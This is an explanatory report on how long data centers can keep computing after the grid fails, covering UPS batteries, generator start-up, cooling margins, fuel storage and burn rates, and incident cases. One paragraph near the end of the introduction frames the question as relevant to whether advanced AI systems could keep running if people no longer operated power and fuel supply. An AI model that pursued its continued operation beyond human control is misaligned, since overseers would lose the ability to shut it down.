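# How long data centers can run after losing grid power

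## What keeps a data center running when the grid fails

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Most data centers buy their electricity from the public grid. When the grid fails, batteries at a typical site power the computers for some minutes, and then diesel engines take over. The engines can run for as long as they have fuel and keep working.

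Data centers differ widely in how much power they need to keep running. According to *Data Center Power*, an overview from IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, a smaller company's data center typically uses 1 to 20 megawatts (MW), and a large cloud provider's uses 100 MW or more. AI data centers, built mainly for the chips that train and run AI models, can be much larger. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was planned to reach 1,200 MW two years after construction began, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

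### From the substation to the rack

A site of a few megawatts can connect to the local distribution network, at 13,200 or 34,500 volts for instance. A site above about 100 MW should connect directly to the high-voltage transmission grid, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, a review by Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026). Servers run at far lower voltages, so the path from the grid to the servers is mostly a series of voltage reductions.

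*Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes a generic path for electricity from the grid to the servers that isn't based on any one manufacturer's design. Large transformers at a substation reduce the incoming power to the medium voltage that the campus uses. Switchgear, an assembly of breakers and switches, then divides it among cables that each feed one module of the site. In the paper's worked examples, a module serves 2.5 MW of computers. It has its own transformer (the output is typically 480 volts), a switchboard, an automatic transfer switch, a standby generator, four UPS units with their batteries, and twelve distribution units that feed the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers.

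An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) usually consists of a converter from alternating to direct current, a battery, and a converter back to alternating current. In an "online" UPS, all the power always passes through both converters, which shields the servers from grid disturbances. A "standby" UPS lets grid power bypass the converters and switches to the battery only when a disturbance occurs. Disturbances short of a blackout can trigger this switch. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a transmission line fault in Virginia after which so many data centers switched to backup power that demand on the grid abruptly fell by 1,500 MW.

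The standby generator connects between the module's transformer and its UPS, and the transfer switch selects whether the grid or the generator feeds the module. Nothing further out, including the substation and the large transformers, has to work during an outage. The generator also powers the module's cooling, which the batteries usually do not.

Many generators stand on a "belly" fuel tank, from which the engine's own pump can usually draw. Sites that cannot store all their fuel next to the engines keep it in bulk tanks and use separate pumps to refill smaller auxiliary tanks. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *The nine major steps of designing generator fuel systems* advises sizing those pumps at two to four times the peak demand for fuel, so that they run intermittently. Sites with bulk tanks can use most of their diesel only while the pumps work and have power.

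Industry standards have begun to treat a data center's generators as its primary power source and the grid as the alternative, according to *Backup Power Is Primary Power* in the trade magazine Mission Critical. The grid still supplies the power day to day, but designers base their plans on the equipment the operator controls.

Some of the electricity turns into heat before it reaches the chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives losses of 2 to 3 percent in distribution, 2 to 4 percent in the UPS, 4 to 6 percent in the rack power supplies and 8 to 12 percent in the regulators on the circuit boards. With these losses combined, 77 to 85 percent of the electricity reaches the chips.

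### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and spare machines

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. Epoch AI gives the example of Seattle, which uses about 9 million MWh a year, or an average of about 1,000 MW over the year's 8,760 hours. Generators are rated in megawatts, while the energy in batteries and fuel tanks is measured in megawatt-hours. Running time is the stored energy divided by the load, so adding generators lets a site carry a larger load but doesn't make the same tank last longer.

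How long a data center can run on its generators is the energy its stored fuel can generate divided by its facility load. The facility load is the IT load (the power drawn by servers, chips, storage and network equipment) plus cooling, power losses and everything else on the site. Dividing by the IT load alone is a common error. The ratio of facility load to IT load is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), and Challa and colleagues plan with values from 1.10 to 1.30. For example, a site with an IT load of 100 MW and a PUE of 1.2 has a facility load of 120 MW. If its tanks hold enough diesel to generate 1,440 MWh, the fuel lasts 12 hours. Dividing by the IT load would give 14.4 hours, which is 20% too long.

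N is the number of units that the full load requires, and N+1 is one more than that. For 100 MW of computers, Challa and colleagues need three sets of large transformers and install four, which is N+1. The same site has 40 modules and so needs 40 generators, but their basic design includes no spare. If one engine fails to start, 2.5 MW of computers go down when their batteries run out. A 41st generator would help only if the switchgear could send its output to whichever module had lost its own. For this reason, the engineers insist that redundancy depends on the whole power path and that duplicating one component is not enough.

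Some operators go further and build 2N, a complete second set of power paths. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, grades designs from Tier I to Tier IV by how much redundancy they have. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes the usual arrangement at Tier III as N+1 for the grid supply and the generators and 2N for the UPS and the distribution behind it. A higher Tier adds components and paths but does not raise the institute's minimum fuel reserve, which is 12 hours at every Tier, according to *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's Internet exchanges depend on the grid.

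### Batteries, then fuel, then deliveries

Batteries power a data center until its generators are running, and typically last 5 to 10 minutes. A 100 MW IT load uses only about 8 MWh in five minutes. Much larger batteries exist, and Mohammadi and colleagues discuss installations that could power a whole site for one to four hours. If the generators don't start, or if a site has none for its chips, as is true of some of the largest AI data centers, computing stops when the batteries are empty.

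Once the generators have taken over, the fuel on site limits how long a data center can keep running. A site's autonomy is how long it can run on the energy stored there, without deliveries. Published figures range from the 12-hour minimum to 48 hours, the upper figure given by Microsoft, a hyperscale operator. In the example above, 12 hours of fuel provides about 170 times as much electricity as five minutes of battery. An operator can make the fuel last longer by switching off part of the computing, which is called load shedding within the site.

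Once on-site fuel runs out, a data center depends on deliveries and on its engines. Many operators have contracts with suppliers to bring diesel during an outage, with or without guaranteed priority. Shreedhar and colleagues give the running time as "beyond on-site fuel, if deliveries arrive", and warn that an outage over a wide area may disrupt those deliveries. A site with regular deliveries has no fixed time limit and can run for days or longer, until a delivery fails to arrive or too few engines still work to carry the load.

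Sites with their own gas-fired power plants don't fit this sequence well. Epoch AI describes the Abilene site as starting out with its own gas turbines and connecting to the grid later. Such a plant could run for a very long time after a grid failure. But its fuel normally comes through a pipeline as the turbines burn it, which counts as continuous delivery, so the site would lose power almost immediately if the pipeline shut.

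### Heat and the network

Servers need cooling as well as electricity, because nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, that heat can halt the work while the backup batteries are still nearly full. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, states that chillers and pumps typically have no UPS. They stop when the grid fails and restart on generator power, while the servers keep running on batteries. Air-cooled servers could usually keep running at full speed for at least a minute, and often several, before they had to slow down to avoid overheating. For liquid cooling, which modern AI data centers use, measurements put the margin at about 30 seconds. Those measurements came from servers rated at 160 watts or less, and ASHRAE notes that today's servers draw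 much more.

*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) reports simulations in which a system with neither UPS-backed cooling equipment nor a store of chilled water went over its temperature limits within seconds of losing power. Putting the pumps and fans on UPS power helped somewhat, and adding tanks of chilled water helped most. Wild works for Cundall, an engineering consultancy that offers this kind of modelling, but the simulated temperatures came within 0.2°C of those in a live power-loss test. Wild also describes a failure in Sydney in which the returning water was so hot that the chillers shut down again a few minutes after restarting.

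Over days, water may also become a limit. One of the two common cooling methods that Epoch AI describes evaporates water in a cooling tower. A site that uses it needs water for as long as it runs at full load, and the outage may have stopped the utility's pumps too.

The other outside dependence is the network, and a data center can lose traffic even while it has power. When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, data centers in both countries switched to backup power and kept operating, but traffic at four large Internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes. It then settled at about the level of an ordinary night, according to Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out*. *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage* (Aben and de Kock, 2025) found no significant change in the routing sessions through which networks exchange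 information about where to send traffic, even while end users had no Internet. Most likely, the core of the network stayed up and its users went offline, though the links in between were affected as well. Backup power at key telecom sites ran out quickly, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Iberian Outage Hits Telcos*.

So whether a site has power is a separate question from whether its service is reachable. A site has power if electricity is getting to its computers, and a service is reachable if a user somewhere else can get an answer from it. A data center with its outside links cut can still compute, and an AI training run with its data on site might carry on for some time with no users. A service can also stay reachable after its site goes dark, if the traffic moves to another site. How much this helps depends on where the other site gets its electricity. Shreedhar and colleagues withdrew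 test addresses from one location at a time and watched where the traffic went. In the median case, two thirds of it moved to the four nearest sites. When the withdrawn location was in continental Europe, more than half of the traffic that moved to those neighbors stayed on the same interconnected grid.

### The question

The question is how long data centers can keep computing if the grid fails and stays down, with and without fuel deliveries. Run time starts when grid power stops and ends when the IT load loses electricity or the equipment has to shut down for lack of cooling. A data center that loses contact with its users still counts as running. So does one that keeps only some of its computers on, but the share must be stated. The question applies both to a single site and to all data centers together. For all of them together, the answer is a curve showing the share still running over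 time, because sites shut down at different times.

Most blackouts end too soon to fit the assumption that the grid stays down. Shreedhar and colleagues collected eight grid events from official investigations, ranging from Great Britain's in August 2019, which lasted 15 to 45 minutes, to Texas's in February 2021, which left some customers without power for four days. Only four of the eight left any customers without power for more than 12 hours. Past blackouts can therefore test an estimate for the first hours and days much better than for the weeks after.

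How long data centers can run without the grid matters to a dispute over whether advanced AI systems could keep operating if people no longer ran the power stations and the fuel supply. Either side needs an estimate of how long existing data centers would run on their own reserves, because the AI systems, or any people left, would have to find another source of power before those ran out.

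## The first minutes: batteries and generator start

After the grid fails, a data center typically needs about a minute to get its generators running and connected. Most sites have at least five minutes of battery, which leaves time for a second attempt if an engine doesn't start, and a little time for a technician to intervene. If the generators can't be started and connected in that time, the site loses power within minutes, however much diesel it has.

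### From loss of voltage to generator power

While the batteries last, the site's controller has to detect the loss of voltage, start the diesel generators, synchronize them and transfer the load to them, according to Google Cloud's (2026) account of a power failure at a London data center. Other large sites follow much the same order. The times below for engines, switches and chillers are typical design values, and individual sites differ.

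The UPS acts first. An online UPS powers the servers without interruption. A standby UPS has to switch over, which takes less than 20 milliseconds according to Mohammadi and colleagues. Capacitors in the servers' power supplies can bridge a gap of about that length.

The controller then waits a few seconds before starting the engines, because most disturbances are over by then. Electric heaters keep the engines warm, and a warm diesel engine reaches running speed about 10 seconds after the start signal. A generator that feeds only its own module can take the load right away. When several generators feed shared conductors, each has to match the others in voltage, frequency and phase before its breaker closes, because connecting generators out of step can wreck them. This matching adds 10 seconds to a minute for a large bank of engines.

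Transfer switches then disconnect the site from the grid and connect it to the generators, which takes less than a second. The UPS moves its load from battery to generator power over about 10 to 30 seconds, because a diesel engine can slow down or stall if it takes on its full load at once. Pumps and fans restart in stages for the same reason. The chillers come last, and full cooling may take five to ten minutes to return because their controllers have to reboot and their compressors go through a start-up routine. Some newer chillers need only a minute or two.

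### Batteries, flywheels and batteries in the rack

Most data centers use a battery UPS that can carry the full load for 5 to 15 minutes. In a central design, each unit serves 2 to 5 MW, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets grid reliability standards.) Central batteries have their own room, where staff can test and replace them without disturbing the servers. Having several minutes of battery power also leaves time to deal with a slow or failed generator start. The drawbacks are year-round conversion losses and the need for new batteries every few years.

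A diesel rotary UPS replaces the battery with a heavy flywheel. When the grid fails, the flywheel keeps a generator turning for 10 to 30 seconds while a clutch connects a diesel engine to the same shaft. These machines save the space and upkeep of a battery room, and they can power cooling pumps as easily as servers. But the flywheel leaves time for only one or perhaps two attempts to start the engine, so a site that relies on these machines needs spare units.

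Other operators put small batteries inside the racks. NERC gives 3 to 4 kW as the usual size of one unit, and run times are typically between 90 seconds and five minutes. A faulty unit affects only one rack, and the operator can buy batteries as the racks arrive. Batteries or large capacitors in the rack can also smooth the power swings of AI training clusters before they reach the grid. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) describes how a cluster's power draw can change by megawatts within a second. Rack batteries don't power the pumps and chillers, which need their own backup.

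All three devices store very little energy compared with what a long outage requires. A load of 10 MW for five minutes uses 10,000 kW × 5/60 hours, or about 830 kWh. The same calculation for other times gives:

| Time to cover at 10 MW | Energy needed |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds (flywheel) | 83 kWh |
| 5 minutes (battery UPS) | 830 kWh |
| 15 minutes (large battery UPS) | 2,500 kWh |
| 4 hours | 40,000 kWh |
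| 24 hours | 240,000 kWh |

Running a data center for a day takes 288 times as much energy as running it for five minutes. Huang and colleagues describe a battery that Meta is installing beside a solar farm in New Mexico, which can deliver 50 MW for four hours and so stores 200 MWh. It would run a 10 MW load for only 20 hours. A 100 MW site would need twelve of them to get through one day, and more to run the cooling, which UPS batteries often don't power but a day-long battery would have to. About two tanker trucks of diesel would power the 10 MW site for a day. Huang and colleagues list diesel's energy density and fast starting among the reasons it has remained the standard for long outages.

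A UPS battery must be able to discharge fully in five minutes, so its buyer pays mainly for power. The buyer of a day-long battery pays for energy and uses only a small part of the power its cells could deliver.

### Cooling during the gap

Dense racks leave much less time to restore cooling than conventional ones. Huang and colleagues put a conventional rack at 7 to 10 kW and an AI rack at 30 to 100 kW. Suppose a cooling loop holds 100 liters of water per 100 kW rack, the pumps run on UPS power, and only the chillers have stopped. Warming a liter of water by 1°C takes 4.2 kilojoules, so the loop warms by about 14°C a minute. If the chips can tolerate water 20°C warmer than usual, operators have less than a minute and a half to restart the chillers. With 10 kW racks on the same loop, they would have 14 minutes.

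If the pumps stop too, only the small amount of that water next to the chips absorbs heat, which is why ASHRAE gives liquid-cooled servers a margin of about 30 seconds. The engines need longer than that to start and take over the load. A site with dense liquid-cooled racks therefore has to run its pumps from a UPS, and needs either chillers that restart quickly or a tank of cold water to provide cooling in the minutes that follow.

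The air in a data hall heats up more slowly. Google Cloud (2026) also reported on an outage in the Netherlands on 15 July 2026, which began with a 3-millisecond voltage drop. A utility breaker tripped in response, and the cooling failed. According to Everywan, a technology vendor that retold Google's timeline, the hall took 2 hours and 5 minutes from the electrical fault to reach 44°C. The cooling failed after the fault, so the hall may have heated up faster than that. Google started shutting machines down after 3 hours and 31 minutes, when four storage nodes had already failed. Cooling returned more than an hour later, once the facility's team had connected a portable UPS to the chiller controllers. By the definition used here, the equipment's run time ended at about three and a half hours because a few controllers lacked backup power. The interruption to Google's services lasted 14 hours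 and 55 minutes.

### How the start fails

The best survey evidence on failures comes from the Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026). Half of the operators surveyed in 2025 reported an outage with some impact in the previous three years, and power was the main cause of 45 percent of the most recent outages. In a separate 2026 survey, 129 respondents who had had a major power-related outage named up to three of the most common causes. Of these respondents, 39 percent named UPS failures, 34 percent named transfer switches, such as those to the utility supply, and 28 percent named generators.

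These figures are shares of outages. They don't give the chance that a generator start will fail, because nobody counted the successful starts. The UPS probably ranks first because it carries the load every day and can fail at any time, while a broken generator does no harm until the grid goes down. Still, the list closely matches the order of events after a blackout, and Donnellan and colleagues state that transfers to generators sometimes fail.

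The London outage is the best documented recent case. The site has two main grid feeds, either of which can carry the full load, and a bank of generators shared by the whole facility. A generator test on 14 October 2026 had found problems, and engineers had opened the breaker on feed B to make repairs. At 06:53 on 20 October, a cable fault outside the site cut feed A, leaving the building without grid power. The generators should have started, but the controller sent no start signal because its sensors measured voltage on the grid side of the breakers, where feed B was still live. A redundant controller used the same logic and sensors, so it also failed to send the signal.

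Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controller blocked that as well. They then turned to a standby grid connection. The batteries ran out at 07:00, seven minutes after the fault. Grid power returned to the site at 07:54 and to the data halls at 08:20, but the storage machines had shut down abruptly and needed hours to recover. Most customers' machines were working again by 13:08. Google has since added manual generator starts to its emergency procedure. Staff must complete them before the batteries run out, and they practice the procedure twice per shift.

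A region-wide blackout would probably not have triggered this fault. Both feeds would have been dead, so the sensors would have detected no voltage and, by the logic Google describes, the generators would have started. But there would have been no standby grid connection to fall back on. The case matters more as an example of how one error can stop every generator at once.

Spare engines can't protect against that kind of error, but they help a great deal when engines fail independently. For illustration, if a site needs 40 generators on a common set of conductors and each has an independent 1 percent chance of not starting, the chance that all 40 start is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67 percent. One spare raises the chance of having enough to 94 percent, and two raise it to 99 percent. In the modular layout that Challa and colleagues describe, a failed engine takes down only its own module. A fault in a shared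 controller takes down the whole site in either layout.

Maintenance makes such faults more likely because it puts a site into an arrangement that its designers may not have tested. The London site was running on one of its two feeds when it failed, and Google then suspended planned maintenance at other sites with a similar layout. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) describes a similar case at an AI cloud provider on 10 March 2026. The site was in a temporary power configuration when planned work by the company supplying its power led to an outage across several racks, followed by several more interruptions over the next few hours.

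Batteries can fail as well. When Google's data center in Columbus, Ohio, lost grid power on 29 March 2025, its UPS batteries failed, and more than 20 cloud services ran badly or not at all for 6 hours and 10 minutes, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* (2025). Lithium-ion batteries can also catch fire. In 2025 one overheated uncontrollably while workers were removing it from a South Korean government facility, and the fire disrupted hundreds of systems and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Donnellan and colleagues find that major data center fires have become somewhat more frequent, but they caution that this may reflect the number of new buildings more than the batteries.

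### Leaving a grid that still has power

Data centers switch to backup power much more often than the grid fails, because they also switch when the voltage only dips. The Virginia event that cut demand by 1,500 MW began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrestor, a device that protects a line against surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic controls reconnected the line three times from each end to see whether the fault had gone, which is normal practice. This led to six faults in 82 seconds, each of which lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and pulled the local voltage down to 25 to 40 percent of normal. NERC found that the utility's equipment cleared every fault correctly and disconnected no customers. Data Center Dynamics (2025) counted 60 data centers that disconnected themselves, while Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, give a figure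 of about 70.

NERC traced most of the loss to a rule in the data centers' controls that counts voltage dips. After a set number of dips within a set period, typically three in a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until someone returns it to the grid by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. Diesel rotary machines also usually have to be returned by hand, whereas an ordinary battery UPS goes back to the grid by itself once the voltage recovers.

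The rule is sensible for a single site, because each dip uses up some battery charge and a grid that dips three times in a minute may be about to fail. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data center power at Amazon Web Services, explains that the thresholds are low because switching to battery costs the operator nothing, while a rack that loses power costs a great deal. Designers chose these settings when data centers were too small a load to affect the grid, then copied them from campus to campus, so large numbers of sites now react to the same dip in the same way. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (Xie, Cui and Wierman, 2025) found that grid operators want data centers to withstand much longer dips than equipment standards require UPS units to withstand.

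When a large load suddenly disconnects, the grid has a surplus of power, so frequency and voltage rise and power stations may trip. In 2024 the voltage reached 7 percent above normal before operators brought it down. A larger event followed in the same region on 22 July 2026, after a conductor pulled loose from its fitting. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and in all or part of a dozen other states, a first group of data centers took 2,970 MW off the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Demand fell by about 3,800 MW overall, the most that PJM has ever lost in this way, but the grid was not seriously harmed. The customers returned their load within 30 minutes, according to preliminary findings by the local utility, Dominion Energy, presented alongside Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). Xie and colleagues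 warn that simultaneous disconnections like these could contribute to a cascading failure and a blackout.

These events were also large unplanned tests of the first minutes. Thousands of megawatts moved to backup power at once, and neither NERC nor PJM mentions a data center that went dark. That suggests the switch from batteries to generators usually works, but the evidence is limited. Neither organization set out to count failed starts, and some sites with ordinary battery UPS units will have returned to the grid before they needed a generator.

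Regulators now want data centers to stay connected through short dips. Rules requiring this took effect in Texas on 1 August 2026, and federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first standards for computing loads by the end of December. Those standards will not set a minimum dip that data centers must withstand. PJM expects that requirement in 2027.

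## Working out how long the fuel on site lasts

A data center's run time on stored diesel follows from three quantities:

hours = usable fuel ÷ (facility load × fuel burned per kWh)

The runtime in hours is the usable fuel in gallons divided by the product of the facility load in kilowatts and the burn rate in gallons per kWh. The operator can read the load from the site's meters, and the burn rate is on the engine maker's data sheet. Usable fuel is the hardest of the three for an outsider to establish, because tanks are rarely full and engines can't draw out the last of the fuel.

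### How fast the engines burn diesel

A 2 MW Cummins standby generator burns 141.4 US gallons of diesel an hour at full load, or 0.071 gallons (0.27 liters) per kWh (Cummins, 2019). The generator of the same size in Caterpillar's *Cat 3516C Diesel Generator Sets* (2025) burns about 6 percent less. Diesel contains 10.1 kWh of heat per liter by Caterpillar's reference values, so the Cummins generator turns 37 percent of the heat into electricity.

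Both machines use more fuel per kWh at partial load, since friction and the radiator fan take power whatever the output:

| Load on a 2 MW generator | Cummins, gallons/hour | Cummins, gallons/kWh | Caterpillar, gallons/hour | Caterpillar, gallons/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 141.4 | 0.071 | 133.6 | 0.067 |
| 75% | 107.4 | 0.072 | 104.1 | 0.069 |
| 50% | 82.0 | 0.082 | 75.1 | 0.075 |
| 25% | 46.5 | 0.093 | 43.4 | 0.087 |

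The penalty is negligible down to three-quarters load and about 30 percent at quarter load. At 0.071 gallons per kWh, sites of three sizes need the following amounts:

| Facility load | Gallons per hour | Gallons for 24 hours | Gallons for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 710 | 17,000 | 34,000 |
| 500 MW | 35,500 | 850,000 | 1.7 million |
| 1,000 MW (1 GW) | 71,000 | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |

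Inkrott also calculates 17,000 gallons a day for 10 MW in *Building a Fail-Proof Standby Fuel System for Data Centers*. Inkrott works for Western Global, which sells fuel tanks, and the largest tank in the recommended range holds 18,175 gallons. To run for a day, the 10 MW site would need one of these tanks and the 1 GW site would need 94. If the 1 GW is only the IT load and the PUE is 1.2, that site would burn 2 million gallons a day.

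A 2 MW generator needs about 6,800 gallons of fuel to run for 48 hours, whether the site has one generator or 250. A very large site can therefore store as many hours of fuel as a small one by putting a tank under every generator, although refilling the tanks during an outage is much harder at the large site.

### What standards require and operators hold

The most widely quoted requirement is the Uptime Institute's minimum of 12 hours of fuel on site. According to a report in Mission Critical, it came from a committee of 29 data center owners discussing what Tier I, the lowest grade, should require. Each Tier includes the requirements of the Tiers below it, so the new minimum applied to all four. The committee specified 12 hours "at 'N' capacity", which excludes spare engines from the calculation.

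The higher Tiers protect a site from its own equipment failures but don't lengthen the time it can run without the grid. Uptime Institute (2021) describes Tier II as adding spare components, Tier III as adding a second path so that staff can shut down any component for maintenance, and Tier IV as containing the effects of a fault before they reach the computers. According to Uptime Institute's *Tier Myths and Misconceptions*, assessors grade a site on whether its design allows maintenance and withstands a fault, rather than on the number of spares. A Tier III site may well hold more fuel than a Tier I site, since its staff must be able to empty a tank for repairs while the engines run from others. But a Tier IV certificate on its own supports an estimate of only 12 hours at design load.

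*prEN 50600-2-2:2026* (2026), CENELEC's draft of the next edition of the power supply part of Europe's data center standard, EN 50600, requires fuel storage "appropriate to the planned service level agreement" for replenishment, maintenance and repair. The clause does not set a number of hours, so an operator whose supplier promises diesel within a few hours could justify a small tank. That is reasonable when a local cable has failed, but much less so when the outage covers a whole region and all the supplier's customers need diesel on the same day.

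Older German government guidance, *S 1.56 Emergency power system*, recommends fuel for at least 48 hours, and up to 120 hours where the need for availability is high.

Figures for individual sites mostly fall between 24 and 96 hours. The developer of NorthTown, a planned data center in San José, California, with a maximum demand of 97.3 MW, set a minimum of 24 hours in DayZen's *NorthTown Backup Generating Facility SPPE Application* (2025). Customer contracts at four data centers in England require enough storage capacity for 36 hours of fuel, according to *Permit BP3800PZ* from the Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator. Many sites store enough for 48 or even 72 hours, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026), and one in London's Docklands generally keeps 72 hours' worth, according to its Environment Agency permit. The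 energy news outlet Latitude Media gives 96 hours as the most that diesel generators at data centers can run on stored fuel.

These numbers are hard to compare because few are given with the load they are based on. A site with 48 hours of fuel at its design load might run for four days at its current load. If the 48 hours is based on the current load, the fuel will last less time as customers add servers. Figures that operators give during an outage are better evidence because they reflect the actual fuel stock and load. On 26 October 2025 a grid disturbance put an Equinix data center in Barcelona on generator power, and its staff reported more than 30 hours of fuel, according to ITLDC's *Utility Power Disturbance* (2025), a notice from a hosting company with equipment there.

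### Turning a tank into hours

Permit files are the best public source of real tank volumes. England requires an environmental permit for sites whose engines can together burn fuel at 50 MW or more, measured as heat (the thermal input), and the permit documents often list the tanks. American air permits are less useful. Fuel tanks are typically exempt from them, according to ALL4's *Data Center Webinar* (2026), a consultancy's presentation on permitting in Virginia.

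Amazon's planned campus at Didcot, in Oxfordshire, makes a good worked example because both the tanks and the engines are on file. Bruce (2025), in *Permit Application Supporting Information*, lists 122 main generators, each with its own belly tank of 19,300 liters. The data sheet for these engines, Cummins' *Exhaust Emission Data Sheet C3500 D5e* (2021), gives their fuel use at four loads, and dividing the tank by each gives the run time:

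| Load on each engine | Liters per hour | Hours from a full 19,300-liter tank |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 725 | 27 |
| Three-quarters | 549 | 35 |
| Half | 370 | 52 |
| One quarter | 201 | 96 |

So the same tank could accurately be described as holding 27 or 96 hours of fuel. Each of the four generator compounds also has a top-up tank of about 40,000 liters, but these would add less than two hours with every engine at full output.

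A second estimate uses the campus's total thermal input of about 925 MW. At 10.1 kWh per liter of fuel, that is roughly 92,000 liters an hour. According to the application, the site holds about 2.4 million liters, which would last 26 hours. The two estimates agree to within an hour.

The Didcot application also models the air pollution from a 72-hour power cut, but without deliveries, the fuel on site would last that long only if the engines ran at about 35 percent of full load.

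The second method works even where the engine's data sheet isn't public. A site in Hayes, west London, has two buildings, each with ten bulk tanks of 70,000 liters and 22 day tanks (small tanks that feed the engines directly) of 2,000 liters (Environment Agency, 2025). Together the buildings hold just under 1.5 million liters. The engines' combined thermal input is about 283 MW, which means they burn about 28,000 liters an hour at full output. At that rate, full tanks would last about 53 hours, twice as long as at Didcot.

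The formula can also be used to find the largest load that a fuel store can support for a given time. Centro, the smallest of the four English sites with the 36-hour contract, can store 78,366 liters, which is enough for 36 hours only if its facility load stays below about 8 MW.

### Why the real figure differs

The calculations so far assume full tanks, but the contract for those four sites covers storage capacity, not how much diesel is in the tanks on a given day. Monthly tests use some of the fuel, and operators may also let stocks run down on purpose. In April 2026, when war in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40 percent in the United States and up to 80 percent elsewhere, the Uptime Institute noted that sites on stable grids could temporarily lower their storage minimums to avoid buying at the inflated price. That saves money in most years, but diesel tends to be expensive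 when it is scarce, so tanks could be lowest when deliveries are least dependable.

Part of a tank's nominal volume is also unusable. The engine draws fuel from a little above the bottom to avoid water and sediment, and the tank needs some air space at the top. The unusable share varies by tank, but a rough estimate is 10 percent.

The load usually matters more than either of these. Data centers are built for the load they expect once they are full of equipment, and many run well below it. Take the 10 MW site with five Cummins generators and tanks holding 34,000 gallons in total, nominally enough for 48 hours. If 10 percent of the volume is unusable, full tanks last 43 hours at full load and half-filled tanks last 19 hours. If the site draws only 6 MW, shared among all five engines, full tanks last 66 hours and half-filled tanks last 30 hours. The burn rate differs by only about 6 percent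 between the two manufacturers, so it contributes very little to the range of 19 to 66 hours.

Spare engines lengthen the run time if they have their own fuel. The 40 main generators planned for NorthTown are rated at 3 MW each, and eight of them are spares. If each had a tank holding 24 hours of fuel at full output, all 40 sharing the 97.3 MW load could run for about 30 hours. If the spares stayed off, a fifth of the diesel would go unused until someone started them or pumped it out. A permit that gives only the total fuel on site is therefore not enough to work out the run time. The Environment Agency's *Permit QP3706LH* records 691,200 liters at one site, but that fuel is divided among sixteen engines, each with its own 42,000-liter bulk tank and 1,200-liter day tank.

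Separate tanks cause a further problem when the engines carry unequal loads. Suppose half of the Didcot generators ran at full load and the other half at half load. The heavily loaded half of the site would lose power after 27 hours and the rest after 52, unless staff moved diesel between tanks. Dividing all the fuel by the total burn rate would give a single figure of 35 hours, but the estimate for a site like this should be a range of times for different parts of the building. Another English site, described by the Environment Agency, has a 24,000-liter belly tank under each generator and no bulk tank, so an engine that ran out early could get more fuel only from a truck or from other generators' tanks.

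Shared bulk tanks avoid the imbalance but depend on pumps. The site in the Environment Agency's *Permit YP3329SB* has 37 day tanks of about 1,000 liters each, and pump rooms in the generator buildings fill them from four underground tanks. A 2 MW engine at full load would empty a tank of that size in under two hours. According to the agency, the Hayes day tanks also hold about two hours of fuel. If the pumps stopped at either site, engines at full load would stop within about two hours. The CENELEC draft recommends that designers consider how equipment such as fuel pumps gets its power.

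Diesel also deteriorates. Water, microbes, particles and oxidation products build up in the tank and can clog filters and damage injectors. According to the Uptime Institute, the usual advice is to keep mineral diesel for up to two years and biodiesel, or blends containing it, for up to one. The main ingredient of biodiesel absorbs water and feeds microbes. Operators can store diesel indefinitely if they test it regularly and "polish" it, or circulate it through filters to remove contaminants. Hydrogenated vegetable oil, a substitute that many engine makers approve, doesn't support microbial growth.

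The formula can't represent bad fuel as a percentage, because bad fuel stops engines instead of shortening their run by a known amount. It can also stop several at once, since engines at one site often have diesel of the same age from the same supplier. A site may pass its short monthly tests and still have trouble some hours into a long run, when the engines draw from lower in the tank. The first delivery in an outage can also stop the engines, because refilling may stir up sediment and clog the filters, according to the German guidance.

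### Making the fuel last by switching off computers

An operator who expects a long outage can shut down part of the computing to make the fuel last longer, though this helps less than one might expect. For example, a site with an IT load of 10 MW and a PUE of 1.2 has a facility load of 12 MW. Six 2 MW Caterpillar generators carry that load at full output, and 19,200 gallons of usable fuel last them 24 hours.

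Suppose the operator shuts down three-quarters of the servers completely, since idle servers still draw a good deal of power. The fuel then lasts less than four times as long, or under 96 hours, because cooling power doesn't fall in proportion to the IT load. Of the 2 MW that the site uses for everything except computing, assume that 1 MW is fixed (pumps, fans, controls, lighting and losses in equipment that stays on) and the other half follows the IT load. The facility load then falls from 12 MW to 3.75 MW. The site uses 31 percent of its former power to do 25 percent of the computing, and its PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

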